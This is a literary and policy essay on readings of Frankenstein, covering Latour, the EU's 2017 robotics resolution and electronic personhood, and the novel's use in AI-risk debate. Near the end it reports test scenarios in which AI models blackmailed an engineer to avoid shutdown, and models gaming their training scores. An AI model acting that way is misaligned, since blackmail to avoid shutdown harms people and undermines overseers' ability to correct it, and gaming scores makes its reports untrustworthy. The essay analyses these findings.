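Both theories assume that the creature could have turned out well. Latour quotes what the creature says on the glacier: "I was benevolent and good; misery made me a fiend." In the next sentence the creature adds, "Make me happy, and I shall again be virtuous." The first claim is about its past and the second is a prediction, and the evidence for them is different.

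The account of the creature's past has good support, if the creature is telling the truth. After the De Laceys reject it, it declares "everlasting war against the species", yet it jumps into a river to save a drowning girl. Its kindness seems to have survived a great deal of misery. However, other characters suffer without becoming murderers. Justine is executed for a crime she did not commit, and the De Laceys have lost their money and their country for helping a stranger. But Justine has Elizabeth and the De Laceys have each other, while the creature has nobody, which is what it complains about.

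Victor destroys the mate that was supposed to make the creature happy, so the prediction goes untested. There are signs, though, that one loving person would not have been enough. The creature seizes William because it thinks he is too young to have learned a horror of deformity, but William screams and calls it an ogre. Even Walton, who knows what the creature has suffered, shuts his eyes when he sees its face. A devoted Victor could have taught and protected the creature, but he could not have made other people look at it calmly. In Binder's robot story of 1939, the maker does everything right, and his neighbours still hunt the robot.

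Victor might have helped the creature by vouching for it. Nobody in the novel introduces the creature to anyone, so Shelley leaves open whether an introduction would have worked. Victor had time to try, since nearly two years pass between the creature's waking and its first murder. Real inventors may get less warning. If a product spreads quickly, or does harm that takes decades to appear, its makers can be willing to care for it and still be too late.

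The lines from *Paradise Lost* on the title page are weaker evidence than Winner believed. He called them the best single statement of Shelley's view and read them as a complaint about insufficient care. But Adam asks whether he ever requested to be made, which is an objection to being created at all rather than to being neglected, so a reader who thinks Victor should never have begun could quote the same lines.

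Even the 1831 remark about mocking the Creator is less of a problem for Winner and Latour than it looks. Hageman (2013), in *Dismembering the Cautionary Cliché*, points out that Shelley's next sentence attributes the terror to the artist's reaction to his own success, without mentioning God.

### Makers who promise to stay

If the only crime is desertion, a maker can answer almost any objection to a project by promising not to abandon it. Latour's publishers used the essay in roughly this way. In their introduction to *Love Your Monsters*, Shellenberger and Nordhaus summarised its lesson as loving technologies like children and not rejecting them "at the first sign of trouble". The Breakthrough Institute said in *The Monsters of Bruno Latour* that the essay had significant implications for genetically modified foods. It may be right, but finding out requires studying the foods themselves.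 Some recent commentators on AI draw the same lesson from the novel, and they too would need to study the technology to know whether they are right about it.

Clive Hamilton's *Love Your Scapegoats* answers Latour by rewriting the plot. In his version, Professor Waldman is the true creator and Victor only an anxious assistant. Victor runs away and has a breakdown, while Waldman stays with the monster and "glories in" it. The change suggests that powerful people often do stand by their technologies, out of pride or for profit, and that this can be the problem, as when an owner keeps a dangerous factory running for forty years.

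Others object to Latour's whole approach. Neyrat, in *The “Political Ecology” of Bruno Latour*, criticises him for promoting technological development. Fotomuseum Winterthur's *geo engineering* contrasts him with the activist Naomi Klein, who insists that the earth is not "our monster" and that people should fix themselves instead of trying to fix the world. Her objection works well for the climate, which nobody made, but less well against his claim about technologies.

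Latour could reply that a promise to stay means following the consequences through, not just defending the product. But he did not say who would hold the makers to it. Victor could have promised to stay, and probably meant it, since he expected a grateful new species to bless him, but he changed his mind as soon as the creature opened its eyes. A promise of care is worth much more if someone else can enforce it, so Winner's interest in who gets to plan and refuse a technology usefully adds to Latour's parable.

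### An edition for scientists and engineers

In 2017 the MIT Press published *Frankenstein: Annotated for Scientists, Engineers, and Creators of All Kinds*, edited by David Guston, Ed Finn and Jason Scott Robert. The book was part of the Frankenstein Bicentennial Project at Arizona State University. Through its notes and essays, the editors invite people who make things to think about Victor's responsibilities. They chose the 1818 text, which has Adam's question on its title page and lacks the religious language that Shelley added in 1831.

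The edition leaves its readers free to reject the abandonment reading. Mellor and Nordmann both contributed essays, and they disagree about what kind of science Victor practises. The title of the philosopher Heather Douglas's essay, "The Bitter Aftertaste of Technical Sweetness", alludes to a remark by Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the Los Alamos laboratory during the war. As Physics Today quotes him, scientists who see something "technically sweet" go ahead and do it, and argue about what to do with it only after they have succeeded. Skipping the discussion beforehand is a different fault from Victor's flight, because staying with the bomb afterwards would not have made up for it.

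A book for engineers naturally focuses on what the engineer should have done. This makes it good for teaching responsibility, but it also puts Victor at the centre. Readers who come to the novel for professional guidance may pay less attention to Felix, the villagers and Justine's judges, none of whom made anything.

### How scientists see the story

Finn also worked with Peter Nagy, Ruth Wylie and Joey Eschrich on several papers about how the story affects scientists. In one of these, *Why Frankenstein is a Stigma Among Scientists* (2017), Nagy, Wylie and colleagues argued that the name has become a stigma, a label that discredits a whole group. They said in a footnote that they did not read the novel as a tale of hubris themselves, but that the public mostly does. On their account, people use Frankenstein as a shortcut when they do not understand a new science. Scientists then expect hostility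 and avoid the public, and the public takes their silence to mean they have something to hide.

This cycle is plausible, but the paper is an essay for which Nagy and colleagues did not survey or interview anyone, and it does not show that many scientists feel stigmatised. One of its examples suggests the opposite. In 2016 neuroscientists published an open letter about the risks of people stimulating their own brains without medical supervision, and *Popular Science* reported it with the words "Dr. Frankenstein played with electrodes. Don’t be that guy." The magazine took the scientists' side and compared reckless amateurs to Frankenstein. The definition of stigma that Nagy and colleagues quote also includes loss of status and discrimination, which are hard to find in a profession that, as they acknowledge, the public trusts highly.

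Some scientists do seem to hear a reference to Frankenstein when nobody has made one. In *What Scientists Can Do To Fight The Frankenstein Myth*, the physicist Mildred Dresselhaus was disquieted by President Clinton's call to "see that science serves humanity, and not the other way around". She likened the sentiment to the fear of Frankenstein's monster, though the words she quoted from Clinton do not mention Frankenstein.

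For a later paper, *Facing the Pariah of Science* (2019), Nagy, Wylie and colleagues did talk to scientists. They invited 81 researchers at one American public university, and 12 agreed. All 12 had worked for more than ten years in fields such as genetic engineering, medicine, robotics and AI. Nagy interviewed each for about an hour, picked out common themes and discussed his interpretations with the team. The paper gives the interviewees pseudonyms from Shelley's life and novel, and the AI researcher is called Percy.

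Eleven of the twelve said the public relies on images from popular media to understand science. Eight described Victor as an irresponsible scientist who loses control of his experiment. "Robert", who develops devices to treat disorders of the nervous system, avoids the word "cyborg" because it makes people think of a device that turns on its user. But two of the medical researchers did not see the story as a negative image for their work, and a cancer biologist said that in his area "it is not a thing".

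The paper concluded that Victor is a "feared self", a picture of what scientists are afraid of becoming. But "Agatha", who works on vaccines, saw in him both the appeal and the dangers of doing science outside institutional constraints.

We can't infer from twelve volunteers out of 81 how common any of these views is, and people with strong feelings about Frankenstein may have been more willing to take part. The questions were also slightly leading. One asked what steps they could take "to avoid the mistakes he made", which assumes that Victor is a bad example. The interviews do show that scientists can use the story to think about their own conduct as well as to complain about the public. A cancer researcher called it a cautionary tale about arrogance and said that pride in one's work can make one forget the suffering it may cause.

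None of the scientists quoted in the paper blames Victor for deserting the creature. They talk about arrogance, secrecy and unintended consequences, and several are reassured that science now has rules and colleagues to keep people like Victor in check. "Mary", who genetically modifies crops, said she liked the story but didn't remember too much about it. She said of Victor, "Certainly, I am not like him", and she feels obliged to justify her work to the public.

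## The European Parliament's robot resolution, 2017

On 16 February 2017 the European Parliament adopted a resolution called *Civil Law Rules on Robotics*. Its first recital (a "whereas" clause giving lawmakers' reasons) cites Frankenstein's monster, Pygmalion, the Golem and Karel Čapek's robot to show that "people have fantasised about the possibility of building intelligent machines".

The resolution's list is odd because none of these beings is a machine in the usual sense. Pygmalion is a sculptor in Greek myth whose statue comes to life, the Golem is made of clay, and Čapek's robots are made of artificial flesh. The stories also end very differently, since Pygmalion happily marries his statue and Čapek's robots kill nearly everyone. The members drew no moral from the stories and used them only to show that the wish for artificial beings is old, a fact that could encourage a robot maker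 as easily as warn one.

### What the vote could do

The vote did not change the law. The Commission, the EU's executive, normally proposes EU legislation. Under Article 225 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, a majority of all members of Parliament can ask the Commission for a proposal, but the Commission can refuse if it gives its reasons. Parliament used this power to ask for a directive, a law that each member state must then write into its own legislation.

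The European Parliament's *Civil law rules on robotics*, an official summary, records the vote on the resolution as 451 to 138 with 20 abstentions, but Agence Europe's *European Parliament rejects idea of basic universal income* reports it as 396 to 123 with 85 abstentions. In both counts, the votes in favour exceed the 376 that Parliament needed at the time.

Mady Delvaux, a Luxembourg social democrat, wrote the report behind the resolution. She told Robohub that RoboLaw, a legal research project funded by the Commission, "laid the cornerstone" of the work. Her draft of May 2016 already contained the recital about Frankenstein, and members left it exactly as it was while they rewrote much of what followed:

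| Subject | Draft, May 2016 | Resolution, February 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| AI that surpasses human intellect | Possible within a few decades, and a challenge to human control and survival if nobody prepares | Possible "in the long-term", with no danger mentioned |
| Asimov's laws | Addressed to designers, producers and operators unless robots become self-aware | Addressed to the same people, with no mention of self-awareness |
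| Basis of liability | Strict liability as a rule | The Commission should assess two approaches |
| Effect of a robot's autonomy | Lowers other parties' responsibility | Raises its trainer's responsibility |
| Electronic persons | "specific rights and obligations" | An option "in the long run", with a duty to make good damage but no mention of rights |

The first row matters most. Delvaux (2016), in *recommendations to the Commission on Civil Law Rules on Robotics*, had warned that AI might challenge "humanity's capacity to control its own creation". Parliament cut this warning from the recital but kept the reference to Frankenstein's monster. Parltrack's *Activities of Mady DELVAUX related to 2015/2103(INL)* lists an amendment in which Delvaux herself moved the prospect from "a few decades" to the long term. Some of the fear still appears in a later paragraph, where members called it essential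 to guarantee that humans control intelligent machines "at all times", which the draft had not asked for.

### Rules for the makers

Parliament treated Asimov's laws of robotics as duties of the people who design, produce and operate robots, since the laws "cannot be converted into machine code". A footnote lists all the laws, including a later one about protecting humanity as a whole.

Nevejans (2016), a French law lecturer, called this a misinterpretation in *European Civil Law Rules in Robotics*, a study commissioned by Parliament's legal affairs committee. She pointed out that Asimov wrote the laws for fictional robots and kept them vague because vagueness made better plots. She is right about the stories, but Asimov also compared his laws to the safety features that manufacturers have to fit to ordinary products. Parliament's version is close to that comparison, although "do no harm"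 is still too vague for an engineer to know what to build.

Members attached a more practical, voluntary code of conduct for robotics engineers, which treats "humans, not robots, as the responsible agents". Under the code, engineers should promptly disclose anything that might endanger the public, remain accountable for effects on present and future generations, and design robots so that users can undo an action that goes wrong. A model licence for designers adds kill switches, and requires a favourable opinion from a research ethics committee before anyone tests a robot in a real environment. Victor would have failed on almost every point, above all the last, since he consulted nobody. The code therefore fits the reading that blames his secrecy and haste, not the hubris reading, because Parliament wanted more robotics research and asked for more money for it.

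The abandonment reading also has a counterpart in the resolution's passage on medical devices. People with robotic prostheses depend on repairs and software updates, which the manufacturer may stop providing. Parliament recommended independent bodies that could take over the maintenance, and suggested obliging manufacturers to give them the full design, including the source code, much as publishers deposit books in a national library. Here the maker's desertion harms the patient rather than the creation, and the proposal is a more useful safeguard than a manufacturer's promise of continued support. Nothing in the passage suggests that it was written with Shelley in mind.

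### Who pays for the damage

The resolution is mainly about compensation. The EU's 1985 product liability directive required an injured person to prove the damage, a defect in the product and a causal link between them. Members thought proving all this would be too hard with robots that learn from experience and behave in ways nobody foresaw. They asked the Commission to compare two solutions. Under strict liability, the victim proves only the damage and its cause. Under a "risk management" approach, the person best able to reduce the risk pays, whether careless or not.

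They also had to decide how a robot's learning should affect people's share of responsibility. Under the draft, greater autonomy would have reduced everyone else's responsibility, although a longer "education" would have increased its teacher's. This rule would have rewarded companies for selling robots they could not predict. In the final text, greater autonomy makes the trainer more responsible, and members added that for now "the responsibility must lie with a human and not a robot". Neither rule would easily settle Victor's case, because he made the creature but never trained it, and it learned to speak from the De Laceys without their knowledge.

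Parliament's main suggestion for compensating victims was compulsory insurance, as for cars, with a fund to cover damage by uninsured robots. A public register would link each robot to its fund. In return for paying into the fund, contributors might have limited liability.

In the last option on the list, which became the famous one, Parliament asked the Commission to consider a legal status for the most sophisticated robots as "electronic persons responsible for making good any damage they may cause". The draft's compensation fund could have received investments, donations and payments for the robot's services, which explained where such a person might get its money. Parliament deleted that explanation, so the final text doesn't make clear what an electronic person would pay with.

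Some members disliked the idea from the start. According to Kalogeraki's summary in *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017), Delvaux insisted in the debate the day before the vote that there was no question of treating robots as human. The Estonian liberal Kaja Kallas objected that people could not be active and empowered users if all the responsibility shifted "onto robots or manufacturers".

### The experts' letter

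In April 2018, as the Commission prepared its first strategy on AI, more than 150 experts sent it an open letter against electronic personhood. Nevejans organised the letter and wrote, in an appeal for signatures posted by SIDO (2018), a technology fair in Lyon, that she had modelled it on Elon Musk's open letter. The signatories called the proposed status "ideological and nonsensical and non-pragmatic", as Euronews (2018) reported. The Irish Times' *Robotics experts tell EU to stop relying on science fiction* quotes the letter as saying that the proposal rested on an "overvaluation" of what even the most advanced robots could do, a superficial understanding of how robots learn, and a picture of robots "distorted by science fiction and a few recent sensational press announcements". The complaint about overvaluation is now the most dated of the three, because AI systems have become far more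 capable since.

Nevejans had set out the legal case against the new status in her 2016 study. A company can be a legal person, she argued, only because human beings act for it. If a human also acts for the robot, the new status achieves nothing. If no human does, the law would be treating a machine without a will of its own as able to owe duties. She also asked whether a farm robot could demand leave or a care robot a salary. That goes too far, since legal personhood does not entitle companies to leave, but the draft she was criticising did include "specific rights" for robots.

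The supporters replied that personhood was a way to allocate liability. In *Europe divided over robot ‘personhood’* (Delcker, 2018), the corporate lawyer Stefania Lucchetti said she wanted a status "like companies have", which did not mean that a robot was conscious or could "marry another robot". Delvaux complained that the experts had read only part of her report. According to Hansens, in *European Parliament does not want to give robots human rights*, she pointed out that Parliament had only asked for a study of the option, and that she herself preferred the risk-based approach. She had told EU Reporter that a limited "e-personality" for compensation was "not for tomorrow".

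The supporters had the stronger argument about where the idea came from. Lawyers have treated monasteries and companies as persons for centuries without confusing them with human beings, and Delvaux took her starting point from a legal research project. According to RENFORCE Blog (2018), the letter said the assumption that nobody could hold a human liable for a self-learning robot came from science fiction. But a lawyer can doubt that victims will be able to prove their case for reasons unrelated to science fiction, and Nevejans herself conceded in her study that the cause of an accident might be hard to establish when a robot learns by itself.

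The critics had a stronger case on whether legal personhood for robots would work. A company has assets and directors, while a robot has only the money that somebody sets aside for it. If that money is enough, an insurance fund would do the same job without making the robot a person. If it isn't, the victim is not fully compensated and the manufacturer may avoid liability. The roboticist Noel Sharkey, who signed the letter, told Delcker that the proposal was a "slimy way of manufacturers getting out of their responsibility". Although the critics accused Parliament of believing stories, this is the argument that Shelley's story best supports. It is close to the abandonment reading, since the maker would walk away and leave the robot liable for the harm.

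### A study that feared the fear

Nevejans's study advised Parliament to avoid the term "smart robot" because Western readers, raised on tales such as the Golem, might react badly and hold back the industry. She said people in the Far East do not fear robots, and cited the Japanese comic-book hero Astro Boy. The surveys by Syrdal, Nomura and their colleagues do not support so simple a contrast, because they disagree about which country is more negative. But Nevejans also wrote that the fear was now "rooted in reality", because Musk, Stephen Hawking and Bill Gates had warned about AI. She wanted strict regulation of any research that might make robots conscious.

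Paula Boddington, in a commentary for the University of Oxford (2017), noted that the study seemed to treat the public's fear as something irrational that policy should calm, but to accept the same fear once famous technologists expressed it. She argued that the old stories had always been about a sensible worry, that a being able to judge and act for itself may disobey its maker. Her example was the story of Adam and Eve in Genesis, which the lines on Shelley's title page also refer to. The age of a story does not show that robots are dangerous, but Boddington is right that lawmakers' attitude to the fear matters. They are more likely to write safety rules if they think the fear is reasonable than if they think the public is confused and needs reassurance.

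### From electronic persons to defective products

Parliament dropped the idea in October 2020, when it adopted three resolutions on AI. The one on intellectual property specified that AI should not have legal personality (Lexgo, *European Parliament proposal for a future oriented civil liability framework*). Papakonstantinou and de Hert (2020) disagreed in *Refusing to award legal personality to AI*. The resolution on liability, *Civil liability regime for artificial intelligence* (European Parliament, 2020), passed by 626 votes to 25, with 40 abstentions. It called for a regulation on claims against the operators of AI systems, under which operators of "high-risk" systems would face strict liability (CMS, *Regulating high-risk AI*).

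The EU never enacted that regulation. In 2022 the Commission proposed a milder AI Liability Directive, which would have helped victims prove that someone was at fault, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement. The AI Act of 2024, which is taking effect in stages, puts safety duties on the companies and public bodies that supply or use AI systems, and does not make any system a legal person.

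Compensation now depends mostly on national law and on a new Product Liability Directive, also from 2024, which covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It counts software, including AI, as a product. Manufacturers are liable for defects even if they were not careless, and courts can presume a defect or a causal link when the technology makes proof excessively difficult. These rules address much of the problem Parliament described in 2017, without creating electronic persons. A manufacturer can also be liable after the sale for failing to supply an update that a product needs to stay safe.

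### What the first recital did

The resolution's literary opening was mostly decorative. Members changed the rules on liability, autonomy and personhood between the draft and the final text but left the recital as it was, and they could have deleted it without changing any of the requests. The proposals drew on car insurance, company law and product liability. Even the passages on ethics committees and abandoned prostheses, which suit a reading of Frankenstein, have ordinary explanations in medical practice.

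The recital did affect how outsiders saw the resolution. In SCL's *A Call to Regulate Frankenstein* (2017), lawyers joked that they could not tell "whether the 19th or the 21st century has inspired the legislator". Because the resolution opens with Frankenstein's monster and prints Asimov's laws in a footnote, the later charge that it was science fiction was easy to believe, even though the clause under attack had legal origins.

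Parliament's definition of a smart robot requires "at least a minor physical support", which excludes a program that runs on somebody else's computer. It also requires the "absence of life in the biological sense", which excludes Shelley's creature. The stories may also have encouraged members to think about bodies, since the recital mentions "androids with human features", but the narrow definition probably owes more to RoboLaw, which was about robots too, than to Shelley. By 2020 members were writing about AI systems in general.

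## Frankenstein in the argument over AI risk, 2014 to 2026

In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, about whether people could control machines much more intelligent than themselves. He opened it with his own fable, in which sparrows look for an owl's egg to hatch as a helper before any of them has worked out how to tame an owl. That October the businessman Elon Musk said that with AI "we are summoning the demon", an image closer to Faust than to *Frankenstein*. Both men were discussing AI risk, the possibility that advanced AI systems cause grave harm, including by escaping human control. By April 2018 Musk had also mentioned Frankenstein in his warnings, according to Fortune's *Elon Musk Is Railing Against AI Again* (2018).

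Many writers who have since applied the novel to AI take a different lesson from it. Eileen Hunt, a political scientist at the University of Notre Dame who has also published as Eileen Hunt Botting, has argued at book length that the novel is about what people owe to the things they make. In a 2018 essay for the online magazine *Aeon*, she called the creature a superintelligence, but one shaped by circumstances, as a child is. She pointed out that the creature learns to recognise faces, follow speech and read handwriting, skills that researchers were then training computers to master. That part of the comparison is weak, because most children learn these skills too.

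Hunt's main argument is about upbringing. In WBUR's radio programme *What can 'Frankenstein' teach us about AI?*, broadcast on Halloween 2025, she said that "unthinkable neglect and abuse" make the creature behave monstrously, and that she reads the novel as a study of the dangers of child abuse. She rejected the anti-Enlightenment reading because Shelley knew the science of her day well and attended scientists' lectures. Mellor used much the same evidence of Shelley's scientific knowledge in her case against Victor's science, so it can't settle the matter. Hunt concluded that if AI systems may become something like our children, we owe them an environment in which they can develop humanely.

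Guillermo del Toro's film *Frankenstein* (2025) prompted the programme. Del Toro said his concern was "not artificial intelligence, but natural stupidity", though he had wanted Victor's arrogance to be "similar in some ways to the tech bros". He also said that no generation in history had been "raised right". The film reflects both remarks by adding a war profiteer who pays for the experiment because he wants to live forever, and by giving Victor an abusive father whose cruelty he passes on to the creature. In Shelley's novel, Victor has no investor and his father is affectionate. Some of the resemblance people see between the film and the AI industry therefore comes from del Toro's changes to the story.

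According to Hunt, del Toro has called Mellor's scholarship his Bible. His film's stress on bad parenting fits one part of Mellor's argument, that Victor is at fault for failing to care for the creature.

A technology writer in Every had expected to write about founders and hubris, but after watching the film twice decided that the important part is what happens after the creature wakes. *Monster of the Enlightenment*, in Liberties, said the film showed only how incapable modern Americans are of wrestling with Shelley's questions.

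Writers were still making the comparison a year later. Patricca (2026), in *Time to rein in our Frankenstein monster*, wrote that Victor's great failure was walking away, and added "We are Victor now." The headline fits this moral awkwardly, because Victor tries to rein in the creature when he chases it across the ice, long after he has lost the chance to raise it. Eleven days after Patricca's piece, Luzzi (2026) argued in *AI’s Frankenstein Moment*, an essay for TIME, that the novel can help people understand and address AI.

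### Critics of the comparison

The literary scholar Michael Falk thinks the novel directs attention to the wrong machines. In *Artificial Stupidity*, Falk (2020) used "Frankenstein Syndrome" to mean the public's fascination with superhuman AI that escapes control. (The questionnaire of the same name measures attitudes to humanoid robots.) He called the creature "the first modern superintelligence", too cunning for Victor to thwart. But the creature hardly needs cunning. It tells Victor in advance that it will be with him on his wedding night. Victor assumes that he is the target, arms himself and sends Elizabeth to bed alone, where the creature kills her.

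Falk's main example was GoogLeNet, an image-recognition program from 2014. It could sort pictures into a thousand categories, but could not tell when a picture belonged in none of them. Borrowing from Kant, Falk called this stupidity of judgement, which means having concepts but misapplying them. He concluded that such a system "will never rebel against its human masters". That is surely true of GoogLeNet, but we can infer little from it about current AI systems because they are so much more capable.

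His argument about the people who use machines has held up better. In Edmund Spenser's poem *The Faerie Queene*, from the 1590s, an iron man called Talus punishes wrongdoers for the knight Artegall and obeys him absolutely. Artegall sends Talus to do things he would be ashamed to do himself, supervises it less and less, and ends up worse for having it. The Star reports two cases that fit this pattern. A California court fined a lawyer $10,000 over a brief in which AI had fabricated 21 of the 23 citations, and a Georgia court threw out a divorce ruling after finding that 11 of 15 citations were fabricated. The Star's op-ed blames both on irresponsible makers, but whoever filed the papers resembles Artegall more than Victor, because they had a tool that produced what they asked for and they did not check its output.

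James Cham, a technology investor whom Willison (2024) quotes, makes the more practical complaint that *Frankenstein* captured people's fears about electricity but did not help anyone to "come up with better policies for dealing with electricity". He worries that many critics of AI are likewise expressing fears without helping to improve policy. That is a lot to expect of a novel, and Shelley says very little about electricity. Still, the European Parliament's robot resolution seems to support his point, since its useful proposals owed nothing to the recital about Frankenstein's monster.

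The stories might even do harm. Tom Gammarino argued in *Science Fiction Tried to Warn Us about AI. Or Did It?* (World Literature Today, 2023) that AI Frankenstein stories warn people against intelligent machines but, "far louder than that", promise them a thrilling future. His best example is the metaverse, a virtual world that Neal Stephenson invented for a bleak novel and that Mark Zuckerberg then spent billions trying to build. Gammarino may be right about films, but Shelley's own account doesn't make the experiment appealing, because Victor spends nearly two years alone with body parts, ruins his health and hates the result.

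### Wishes and revenge

Newspapers may have compared Charles Babbage's calculating machines to Frankenstein's creature as early as the late 1820s, as Hunt told WBUR, citing the biographer Miranda Seymour. But two of the first mathematicians to argue seriously that people might lose control of computers referred to other stories instead.

In a talk in Manchester in 1951, Alan Turing said that once machines could think, they would probably soon outstrip us. They would not die, and they could sharpen their wits by talking to each other. He said we should therefore expect them to take control at some stage, as Samuel Butler described in *Erewhon*, and he did not suggest that anyone would have provoked them.

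Norbert Wiener, writing in *Science* in 1960, preferred tales about magic. In Goethe's poem "The Sorcerer's Apprentice", a boy enchants a broom to fetch water but doesn't know the words to stop it. In W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw" (1902), a couple wish for two hundred pounds. They get it the next day, as compensation from the factory whose machinery has killed their son. Wiener argued that a machine might carry out its instructions faster than anyone could intervene, so people had better be sure they had given it the purpose they really wanted. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who writes about AI risk, has made the same point with the story of King Midas, who asked for everything he touched to turn to gold.

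Things go wrong in these stories for a different reason than in Shelley's. The broom has no grievance, so treating it kindly would not prevent the flood. The apprentice needs a better instruction or a way to stop the broom. Victor never gives his creature any instructions. It understands what he wants and destroys it on purpose, and it offers to stop if he will make it happy. Someone who expects AI to go wrong like the broom will therefore work on how to specify goals and how to interrupt a system, while someone who expects it to go wrong like the creature will worry about how people treat it.

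### The comparison, point by point

In November 2026 Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, told an audience at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years" (*'Sock puppets'*, Forbes Australia, 2026). He worried that models are rewarded in training for high scores rather than for helping people, and that they are learning to game the grading. This would lead to misalignment, in which an AI system pursues aims its makers did not intend.

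The danger Christiano describes is much closer to Wiener's magic than to Shelley's novel. The score corresponds to the wish, and the trouble comes from the gap between the score and what people wanted. Victor Frankenstein abandons his creature, whereas this danger arises while the system's makers are measuring what it does and correcting it millions of times.

Hunt might answer that this is bad parenting. She told WBUR that people should follow Turing as well as Shelley, because in 1948 he proposed training machines as we raise children. But Turing's method relied heavily on rewards and punishments, and in 1950 he defined both in a way that did not require the machine to feel anything. Christiano worries about roughly this method. If "raising" an AI properly means whatever training turns out to make it safe, then the advice that AI companies should raise their systems properly is correct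 but unhelpful, because the hard part is finding out which training that is.

In fictional scenarios that researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, described in 2025, AI models from several companies sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. Frankenstein's creature also threatens its maker to get what it needs. But *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) quotes a model's reasoning from one such test, and it contains no complaint about ill-treatment. The model's instructions gave it the goal of serving American interests. It reasoned that decommissioning would end its ability to do so, and that an engineer's affair was the most effective leverage available. Written reasoning is imperfect evidence of why a model acts, but this example looks more like the pursuit of a badly specified goal than like revenge.

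AI can also do harm while following instructions. The economist Erik Brynjolfsson told WBUR that developers who try to build a perfect imitation of a human being, as Victor did, fall into what he calls the Turing trap. Machines that imitate workers concentrate wealth and leave labour with less power, which need not happen when machines help people to do new things. Victor's creature does not replace any workers, so the novel contributes to this argument only the image of a maker intent on copying people.

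The comparison is also uneven on secrecy. Victor tells nobody what he is making, and Justine dies partly because he will not admit it afterwards. AI companies announce their models, and Kutasov and colleagues published an account of how badly one of their own company's models had behaved. Victor should have made a similar disclosure to Justine's judges. But a company still decides what to test and what to publish, and the novel doesn't support openness about everything, since Victor is right to keep his method from Walton.

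Unlike today's AI developers, Victor has no rivals. When he tears up the female creature, the project ends, because nobody else knows how to continue it. Christopher DiCarlo, a philosopher who works on AI risk, told WBUR that about five technology leaders are racing to build artificial general intelligence, a system that could do most of what human minds can do. DiCarlo described Musk as saying that nobody should be doing this, but that he would join in because the others would not stop. A developer in that position could learn all of Shelley's lessons about conscience and still think that quitting would achieve nothing. No character in the novel faces this problem. The investor in del Toro's film puts pressure on Victor but doesn't bring in a competitor. Butler's account of machines improving through thousands of small contributions, none of them decisive, fits this situation better.

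DiCarlo also doubted that people could stop a superintelligent system by unplugging it, because it would be "20 steps ahead of us" and would have found another source of energy. This resembles Victor's position after the creature wakes, when it is stronger and faster than he is and he cannot restrain it, but not that of companies whose models run on computers they can switch off. DiCarlo's argument assumes that the machine has already escaped, when the disagreement is about whether it could. He is more persuasive when he says that there is "a small window of opportunity" to decide how to proceed. On that view, today's developers are in the same position as Victor in his workshop before the creature opens its eyes.

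They will also find it harder to stop, even if the machine is not cunning, because people and businesses depend on AI systems and every month of use makes switching them off more expensive. In the novel, only the De Laceys depend on the creature, who gathers firewood for them.

### The mate and human extinction

According to Hunt, the episode of the female creature most closely anticipates current arguments about AI. She told WBUR that in Orkney Victor conducts "the super intelligence thought experiment" that Bostrom and others later popularised, in which intelligent beings multiply until people can no longer control them.

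Victor's reasoning in the novel is mostly about promises. The creature has told him that "neither you nor any other human being shall ever see us again", and that he and his mate will live on acorns and berries in South America. Victor later sees that this guarantees little. The female could refuse to keep a bargain she never made, and she might be far more malignant than the male. They might hate each other, and if she left, the creature would be alone again and angrier than before. Or they might have children, a "race of devils" who could make human existence "precarious and full of terror". Victor asks whether he has any right, for his own benefit, to inflict this on "everlasting generations".

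The argument about the promise is good and applies fairly well to AI. One system's good behaviour does not guarantee that a more capable successor will behave the same way. The argument about superintelligence applies less well. Bostrom was worried about machines that could improve themselves, whereas the creature has read Victor's journal of the experiment and still has to beg him for a mate because it cannot make one itself. A computer program can also multiply without a mate, because it needs only another computer to run on.

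Two American scientists, Nathaniel Dominy and Justin Yeakel, worked out what the creature's descendants might have done to humanity. Their paper appeared online in the journal *BioScience* just before Halloween 2016 and in print in 2017. It applies the principle of competitive exclusion, which holds that two species that use the same resources cannot coexist if one has even a slight advantage. UC Merced's *The Real Horror of ‘Frankenstein’* (2016) quotes Dominy as saying biologists did not formally define the principle until the 1930s.

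They used the Lotka-Volterra competition model, which ecologists also use to study invasive species. In its standard form, with H humans and C creatures, it looks like this:

- Growth of the human population: dH/dt = r₁H(1 − (H + aC)/K₁)
- Growth of the creature population: dC/dt = r₂C(1 − (C + bH)/K₂)

Here r is how fast a population grows when it has plenty of room, and K is the number the land can support. The terms a and b measure competition. If a is 2, for example, each creature uses up as much of what humans need as two more humans would. As the land fills, the part in brackets shrinks towards zero and growth slows to a stop. If it turns negative, the population falls.

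Dominy and Yeakel took their values for the creatures from Shelley's description. Her creature is eight feet tall, eats a wider range of food than people do and recovers from a gunshot wound (Malone, 2016, *'Frankenstein' predicted concept key to modern biology*). Smithsonian Magazine reports that the pair used traits like these to set the creatures' growth rate at 1.5 times that of humans, and that the result was human extinction in 4,188 years. According to Collins's *Victor Frankenstein*, they also assumed that competition would harm humans more than it harmed the creatures.

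The result depends mostly on that last assumption. In the standard model, the creatures are certain to win if a continent full of them leaves no room for humans (aK₂ greater than K₁) while a continent full of humans still leaves room for them (bK₁ less than K₂). Neither condition includes the growth rates. They affect how long extinction takes, but whether it happens depends on how strongly the two species compete and how many of each the land can feed. Dartmouth's *Professor Dominy’s new paper* (2016) says that Victor's decision was "prudent because it averted our own extinction", but that conclusion follows largely from the assumptions made about the creatures.

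Reports of the paper differ about Europe. Collins says creatures who stayed there could have driven humans to extinction as early as the year 6006. The Christian Science Monitor's *A female Frankenstein would lead to humanity's extinction, say scientists* says Europe's larger population could probably have held them off, though it was doubtful whether the two species could have coexisted. Both say South America would have been worse, because the creatures would have met little competition there, multiplied, and then spread to the rest of the world. When Yeakel reran the calculation for a pair arriving in present-day Manaus, a Brazilian city of about two million, he got roughly 4,460 years.

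Yeakel suggested that the creature's offer might have been "somewhat treacherous", since it proposed the place where its descendants would do best. Nothing in the novel supports this. The creature never mentions children, and it wants to go where nobody will throw stones at it. But neither the creature nor Victor considers the people who already live in South America, even though the creature once wept over the fate of the continent's original inhabitants.

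The ecologist Marc Cadotte told the Monitor that the model ignores direct violence between the two species, and that it is "a pretty big assumption" that beings built from dead bodies could have children. If they could, the children would presumably inherit the traits of whoever supplied the reproductive organs. They would not inherit the creature's eight-foot height, which came from Victor's use of large body parts. Victor could also have made a female who was unable to conceive, but he never considers this.

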